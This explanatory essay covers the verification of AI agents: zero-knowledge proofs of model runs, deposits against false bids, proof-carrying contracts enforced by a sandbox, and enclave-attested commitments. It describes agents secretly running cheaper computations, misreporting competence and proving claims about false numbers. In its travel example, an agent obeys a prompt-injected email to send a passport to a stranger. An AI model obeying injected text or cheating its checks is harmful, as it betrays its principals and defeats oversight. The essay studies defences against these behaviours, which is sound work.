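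Anchuri and colleagues recommend their method for provers who respond to incentives and face penalties. A deposit works here as it did against secret purchases, except that a buyer who is caught also loses her gain. If a false bid gains her G, the deposit is D and the chance of detection is q, cheating pays if

(1 − q)G > qD, or equivalently q < G/(G + D).

If a bidder would gain 20 by cheating and her deposit is also 20, she will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. With a deposit of 180, a 10% chance is enough to deter her. If each random path has a 1% chance of exposing the false bid, the seller needs 69 paths in the first case and 11 in the second.

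Repeated bidding doesn't change this threshold by itself. A seller with a 1% chance of detecting each false bid has a 63% chance of catching a buyer at least once in 100 attempts, but the buyer keeps the gains from the bids that go undetected. With the deposit of 180, the buyer still makes 18 on average from each false bid. Repetition helps deter false bids if a single detection excludes the buyer from the market, because she then also risks her future profits.

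It is hard to know q, the chance of detecting the best forgery a buyer could devise, because experiments test only the forgeries that researchers have tried. A full proof doesn't have this problem. Solberg puts the chance that a false statement passes at about one in 10³¹ for each attempt at guessing the random challenges.

The seller can get a known q cheaply by requiring full proofs for only some bids. The buyer fixes her bid and all the inputs, and a public random draw then selects one bid in ten for proof. A false bid has a 10% chance of being detected, no matter how plausible it looks, so the deposit of 180 is enough. If a proof costs 3.6 cents, the average cost is less than half a cent per bid.

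### The highest of nine runs

A bidder may want to be unpredictable, so that a rival can't bid just above her. Suppose she promises in her published policy to bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. She runs the agent nine times with different random seeds and publishes the highest bid with a proof. The proof is valid because the promised model did produce that bid.

All nine bids are below x with probability (x/100)⁹, so the highest averages 90, compared with 50 for a single honest bid. A rival who bids 60 expects to win 60% of the time but wins about 1% of the time. The bidder who reruns the agent needs only one proof, because she can run it nine times, at a couple of seconds per run, and then prove the bid she likes. If she wanted to bid low, she could publish the lowest of the nine, which averages 10.

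Sable prevents this by not letting her choose the seed. The seed is a hash of the commitment to the weights, the prompt, the rules for choosing tokens and a nonce from the client. Each random choice in the reply comes from a hash of the seed and the token's position. Once these inputs are fixed, the model can give only one reply.

Solberg considers a client who writes the prompt and sends it to somebody else's server. A bidding agent's owner writes the prompt herself, so if she already knows the nonce, she can add a space to the end of the prompt and get a new seed. Nine versions with different numbers of spaces give her nine bids to choose from. She should therefore commit to the weights, the prompt and the rules before the seller sends the nonce. Any part of the prompt that arrives later, such as a market price, has to come from a source she doesn't control.

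The seller could cheat in the opposite direction if he knew every other input, by trying nonces on his own copy of the model until one produced a high bid. He can't do this while the buyer's prompt is hidden, and neither of them can do it if they draw the nonce jointly, as they did for the randomized payment.

She can still refuse to answer. If she can blame a crash once and get a new nonce, she can keep the first bid when it is above 50 and otherwise start again, which raises her average bid to 62.5. With eight such excuses, the average is 85, almost as high as if she could choose freely among nine finished runs. Solberg suggests counting refusals, or sending a nonce only to a server that has already committed to answering.

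An honest prover sometimes has to refuse, because the whole-number model has no defined result if an intermediate value becomes too large. If the weights and the prompt are available, an auditor can run the model to check whether this happened.

The proof shows that the agent drew its tokens with the probabilities the model gave them, but this doesn't make the bid uniform, because a language model asked for a random number may produce some numbers more often than others. An ordinary program that turns the seed into a number between 0 and 100 would be more reliable, and proving its output would take much less computation. The language model could handle the rest of the negotiation.

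### Testing a committed model

A developer who knows the test questions in advance can train a model to answer those particular questions well. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer therefore commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the questions. The developer then proves the model's score in zero knowledge, so the weights stay secret.

Like PAL\*M's attested tests, this could show how the buyer's secret model responds to offers above 70, but without requiring anyone to trust a chip. If the model fails, she can retrain it and commit to a new version, so the auditor has to use new questions each time.

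For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds, and for a 13-billion-parameter model they took 131 seconds. These times cover the model's main operations rather than a complete proof. The system proves nothing about how the developer trained the model, which would take far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a much smaller image classifier.

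### Are proofs and good incentives both necessary?

To prevent bad outcomes, a mechanism needs both rules that don't reward false reports and proof that the winner runs the model it promised. The auctions with shill bids showed that a correct proof alone isn't enough. Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, tries to make this joint requirement precise with a "welfare composition theorem".

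In its model, clients offer m tasks to n AI agents. Each agent has a competence between 0 and 1 for each task, and a completed task is worth its full value multiplied by the competence of the agent that did it. Total welfare is the sum of these values over all tasks. An agent may secretly use a less demanding computation, which lowers the quality of its work by Δ, or it may misreport its competence to get the tasks it prefers, which happens with probability ε. V is the value of the most valuable task.

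The theorem has three parts:

- Without verification, every agent uses the cheaper computation. With ten tasks worth 100 each and a Δ of 0.1, the loss is 100 out of 1,000.
- With perfect verification but no mechanism to encourage honest reports, the loss in the worst case is proportional to nεV.
- With both, the loss is at most proportional to (ε + e^(−κ))V, where κ measures the strength of the proofs. At the usual strength of 128, the second term is negligible.

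The first part is convincing within the model because an agent that nobody checks saves money by cheating and loses nothing. Guo acknowledges that the loss would be smaller if some agents cared about their reputation.

The comparison between the other two parts is weaker than it looks. The proof of the third part gives a bound of (nε + me^(−κ))V, but the theorem drops n and m. With ten agents and Guo's ε estimate of 0.16 for GPT-4, the bound is 1.6V rather than 0.16V. Apart from a constant and the negligible term, the proof's bound is the same as the loss without a mechanism. The mechanism therefore helps only if it reduces ε, which the theorem doesn't prove.

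The third part also assumes that hashes behave like perfectly random functions, so that misreporting and forged proofs are independent. Adding the two probabilities doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

This result comes from a thesis about one simplified market, in which agents meet once and clients care only about total value. It supports the view that proofs and incentives solve different problems, but it doesn't measure how much a real market would lose without either. Guo also notes that the theorem doesn't prove that a market with both is trustworthy.

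The thesis also overestimates how long proofs take. It estimates about 22 minutes for a verified run of a 7-billion-parameter model by multiplying the whole running time by roughly 128. That factor comes from comparing single non-linear steps with single multiplications. Solberg measured a factor of 41 to 50 for a complete run of a model more than four times as large.

To save money, Guo proposes verifying a random 30% of tasks. With a Δ of 0.1, the estimated loss rises from 0.16V to 0.23V, because agents are assumed to cheat on every unchecked task. But an agent that has to deliver its work before the tasks are selected for checking doesn't know which ones will go unchecked. If it forfeits a deposit of at least two and a third times what it would save by cheating whenever it is caught, a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter it from cheating on any task.

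## A contract that demands a proof for every action

A principal can also leave the agent's policy secret and have each action checked before it happens. A family that hires a travel agency's agent doesn't need to know which language model chose the hotel, as long as the agent can't overspend or leak a passport. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) lets the agent reason in any way, but requires every action to come with a machine-checked proof that it keeps an agreed contract. The approach builds on proof-carrying code, a method from 1997 in which a program comes with a safety proof that the recipient checks before running the program.

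Their main example is a three-night trip that requires a visa. The family's agent and the agency's agent sign a contract with these terms:

- The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros to bookings, including fees.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- If it books all three nights and obtains the visa, the agency receives 300 euros that the family has placed in escrow, separate from the travel budget. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

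No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree on an "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The system records each rating and returns it to anyone who later submits the same evidence.

### One booking refused, one accepted

The Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agency's agent asks to book it for the first night at 260 euros. The hotel has no rating yet, and the agent can't produce a valid proof that the booking complies with the contract, so the booking doesn't go ahead. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5, and it gets the same rating when it asks again.

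The agent then asks to book the Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, for 900 euros. The hotel can refuse, which leaves the total at zero, or confirm, which raises it to 900. Both totals are within the budget and the rating is high enough, so the agent can supply a proof and the booking goes through.

Later the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to a stranger's address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads in order to hijack it. The agent obeys, but its request fails because the address isn't the consulate's, so the system doesn't have to recognize the attack. The agent also tries to collect the 300 euros before the visa arrives, and fails. Once it has the visa and all three bookings, it proves that the job is complete and the agency receives the money. The family can't withhold the payment because its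 approval isn't required.

### What the agent has to prove

Let *s* be the state of everything the contract concerns: the money committed, the bookings and ratings, the recipients of the passport and the status of the visa. C(*s*) means that the state keeps the contract. Every tool, such as the one that books hotels, comes with a model D of what it can do. D(*s*, *s′*) means that *s′* can occur at some point during a call that starts in *s*. The agent may see only part of the state. For each call, it has to prove this statement:

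For every state *s* that fits what the agent sees and satisfies C, at least one *s′* satisfies D(*s*, *s′*), and every such *s′* satisfies C.

With 900 euros already committed, a booking for 700 leaves the total at 900 or raises it to 1,600, so a proof exists. A booking for 1,200 could raise the total to 2,100, so the statement is false and no proof exists. If the agent could see only that the total was between 800 and 1,000, it would have to assume the total was 1,000 and could book for at most 1,000 more.

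The condition that at least one *s′* exists is needed because the model of the tool that pays out the escrow has no outcomes unless the job is complete. Without the condition, an agent with an unfinished job could truthfully prove that every outcome keeps the contract, because there would be no outcomes to check.

The world can change while the agent looks for a proof. Meanwhile, a control routine runs at regular intervals and ends the contract with a refund if the deadline gets too close. The agent states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. If more steps pass before the call runs, the agent has to start again from a newer view.

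In an ordinary permission system, someone writes rules in advance about which calls are safe. A limit of 650 euros per night would protect the budget, but it would also block a night at 900 followed by two cheap ones. Under the contract, the parties state only the total. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no rule based on the same information and the same tool models could safely allow more actions. In practice, the agent may still have to give up a safe action because it can't find the proof. Lean's automation can handle sums like these, but no general procedure can settle every statement a contract might require the agent to prove.

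### Which Airlock is running

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the passport, the escrow and the tool credentials. The agent runs in a sandbox inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools. For each tool call the agent requests, the Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. It then checks the proof, carries out the call and adds the proof and the call to a log that both parties can read.

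The family doesn't have to trust the agent, but it must know that the published Airlock is running. An altered version could accept bad proofs or copy the passport, and a correct proof about a booking wouldn't reveal the change. So both parties check an attestation of the Airlock before they sign.

An Airlock is safer with a host that both sides trust, which is one option Ciliberto and colleagues suggest. They also say that anyone may host it, because the parties check what runs, but this is too optimistic. An agency that kept the machine in its office could forge the attestation and take the passport and the 300 euros.

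### Two guarantees and seven assumptions

The commitment guarantee is that the contract's constraints hold from its start until it closes, even during a call and even if the agent is malicious. The completion guarantee is that the contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because a condition such as the escrow is missing, it pays out after the agent has reached the goal, or it terminates under the agreed conditions. If the contract starts and has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. Neither guarantee ensures that the agent will do the job or that a bank will complete the transfer.

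Together, the guarantees rest on seven assumptions, and each could fail in the travel contract:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets the agent prove that 2,100 is at most 2,000 |
| The tool models include everything that can happen | A booking tool records 1,200 euros for a room capped at 900 |
| The control routine starts the contract properly and keeps it until the end | The routine checks the clock too rarely and misses the deadline |
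| The Airlock runs as specified | Somebody changes the booking between the check and the call |
| The records describe the world correctly | A hotel charges a fee that never reaches the record |
| The contract protects what the parties meant to protect | The contract leaves out something the family took for granted |
| The agent has no other way to act | The agent already has its own copy of the passport |

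None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty or skill, so the parties can examine a system once and then use it with any agent. To make this easier, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules that package tools with their models and proofs. For example, a payment company may charge the family as soon as it receives an instruction, even if its reply gets lost. The payment module therefore writes each instruction into a protected register before sending it, and never deletes an entry. The register then accounts for every charge that could still arrive, as long as the company respects the limit in each instruction.

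It is harder to make sure that a contract expresses what the parties want. The travel contract's goal formula requires a hotel for each of three nights and a granted visa, but it doesn't mention a destination, so three hotels in three countries would satisfy it. The agent could also spend 1,900 euros on the first two nights, find nothing for the remaining 100 and let the deadline pass. The family would get its 300 euros back, but if the hotels gave no refunds, it would lose 1,900 euros on a trip it couldn't take, even though every booking complied with the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI agents could search for such outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign.

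The framework's definitions and proofs are available in Lean, with the assumptions stated explicitly. Lean can check that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not whether a particular hotel honors its prices. The paper covers only one agent under one contract. A second paper is planned on several agents that share resources or subcontract work. The work does not yet include measurements of how often agents find the proofs in time, or what it costs to write and run a contract.

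### Proofs that hide the data

The Airlock can check proofs about the family's records because it holds them. An outsider who mustn't see the records needs another kind of proof. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes translating a policy from logic into polynomials and attaching a short cryptographic proof to each action. In the translation, zero stands for "true" and any positive number for "false". The statement *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

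Suppose an agent may send only document 2, and only to recipient 5 or recipient 8. For document *d* and recipient *r*, the policy becomes

(*r* − 5)²(*r* − 8)² + (*d* − 2)².

Sending document 2 to recipient 8 gives zero, while sending it to recipient 7 gives 4. Since squares are never negative, the sum is zero only if both parts are zero. The agent proves that the result is zero, and can do so in zero knowledge, without disclosing *d* or *r*.

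The method can also certify calculations with several steps. To certify that 2² is 4, the agent fills in a table with 2² = 4, 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, and pointers from each step to the one before it. A table with only 2² = 4 fails, even though the equation is true, because the earlier steps are missing.

The method translates "for every" into a sum over the entries of a finite table, so it suits a rule about a definite list, such as every payment made so far. A Lean proof can also cover an unlimited range of possible outcomes. Gabbay notes that a certificate shows only that an action meets the specification, not that the specification is the right one.

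*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* describes a working system for simpler rules, such as upper limits. In its main example, a trading agent proves to a risk agent that a client's order is within a $10 million cap, without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million.

The system uses commitments that anyone can subtract. For example, using the bases 2 and 3 modulo 23, the trading agent can commit to an amount of 4 with a random exponent of 3 by sending 2⁴ × 3³ = 18. If the cap is 7, the risk agent divides 2⁷ by 18 and gets 2, because 18 × 2 and 2⁷ both leave a remainder of 13. The result is a commitment to 3, the difference between the cap and the amount, because 2³ × 3⁸ is also 2. The risk agent does this without learning the amount. The trading agent then proves that the amount and the difference both lie in the permitted range, which it can't do if the amount is above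 the cap.

On one ordinary virtual processor, a proof for numbers of up to 32 bits takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check, and is 608 bytes long. This is fast enough for an agent to produce a proof for every order. A separate authority signs the rules, so a compromised agent can't register a looser cap for itself. Each proof is tied to one order and one nonce. In the tests, the system rejected altered proofs, reused proofs and calls without a proof.

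### A valid proof about a false number

A trading agent whose real order is for $12.5 million can commit to $7.35 million and still produce a valid proof. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* treats this as a more serious limit on such schemes than the cost of the proofs.

In the paper's remedy, an enclave reads the amount from the firm's order system and produces the proof. A cheat might try to combine a genuine attestation with a proof about a different number, so the design ties the two together, and the check fails if anyone replaces either one. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order's reference, and the proof's random challenges depend on a hash of the attestation.

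The enclave must also receive the right data. Amazon's enclaves have no network connection, so everything they read passes through a machine that the other party may not trust. An encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave stops this machine from altering the amount, but the enclave would still read a wrong amount if a clerk had typed one into the order system. The system's tests used a mock attestation service whose signing key anyone could work out, so they show that the software follows the design but not that it is secure on real hardware.

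The travel contract has the same weakness. If a bad hotel posts photos of a better one and gets a score of 8, the agent can correctly prove that booking the bad hotel complies with the contract.

### Permission and execution

An agent with a proof that a policy allows a payment of 900 euros could still pay 1,900. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* argues that no improvement in the proof could solve this problem, because the proof is about a description of the request that existed before the action. Somebody or something has to observe the action when it happens.

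Conditions can also change after permission is given. An agent may have permission to pay 900 euros from an account that holds 1,000, but if another payment of 500 goes out a minute later, the permission is out of date. The paper's prototype ties each proof to an agent, a plan and a nonce, but not yet to conditions such as the account balance.

The Airlock deals with both problems by carrying out the checked call itself and requiring proofs that allow for delay. Its log and attestation provide the evidence that the call took place. The Lean proof in the log shows only that the call was allowed.

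*Proof of Execution* instead produces a signed record that others can check afterwards. Each action in the record points to the decision that allowed it, and each entry contains a hash of the one before. A validator rejects the record if an action went beyond its permission or followed a refusal. In a preliminary prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a larger batch. But the record can pass every check and omit actions the agent took through a second account.

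### What the other side can count on

Suppose the laptop buyer signs a contract that forbids her agent to pay more than 70. Like an attested guardrail, the contract stops the agent from accepting 75 but doesn't require it to accept 68. This hardly matters in a single take-it-or-leave-it sale, because the agent does best by accepting any price it is allowed to pay. But the isolation assumption covers only the agent, so the buyer can still bypass it.

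A contract that only limits an agent's actions works as well as one that specifies its full strategy if the limits rule out the tempting actions and others can work out which of the remaining actions the agent will choose. In the game of chicken, a contract that forbids yielding is enough to make the other player yield. Bidders who want to deprive a seller of revenue only need contracts that forbid bids above 1.

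The family is in a weaker position because its interests differ from the agency's. Suppose two hotels are both rated 8. One costs 600 euros, and the other costs 900 and pays the agency a 10% commission. The contract allows both, so the agent books the second. The agency gains 90 euros and the family spends 300 more than it had to.

The family could add a clause about choosing the cheaper hotel, but the agent could get round it by never looking at cheap ones. A better remedy is to pay the agency a share of the unspent budget, so that booking the cheaper hotel earns it that share of 300 euros. Any share above 30% is worth more than the commission. At 40%, the agency receives 120 euros and the family still saves 180. The agent will then look for the cheapest hotel rated at least 7, so the family should make sure that a 7 is good enough.

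The parties could also write clauses so strict that they allow only one answer in each situation. The contract would then contain a complete policy, and the agent would have to prove that each answer followed it. But the agent could still fail to answer and blame the difficulty of finding a proof.

The escrow can avoid this problem because the agency can collect its payment without any action by the family. In the same way, the laptop buyer could place 70 in an Airlock and let the seller's agent collect his asking price by proving that he has delivered the laptop for no more than 70. The seller could then count on a sale at 68, because the buyer's agent would no longer have to accept it.
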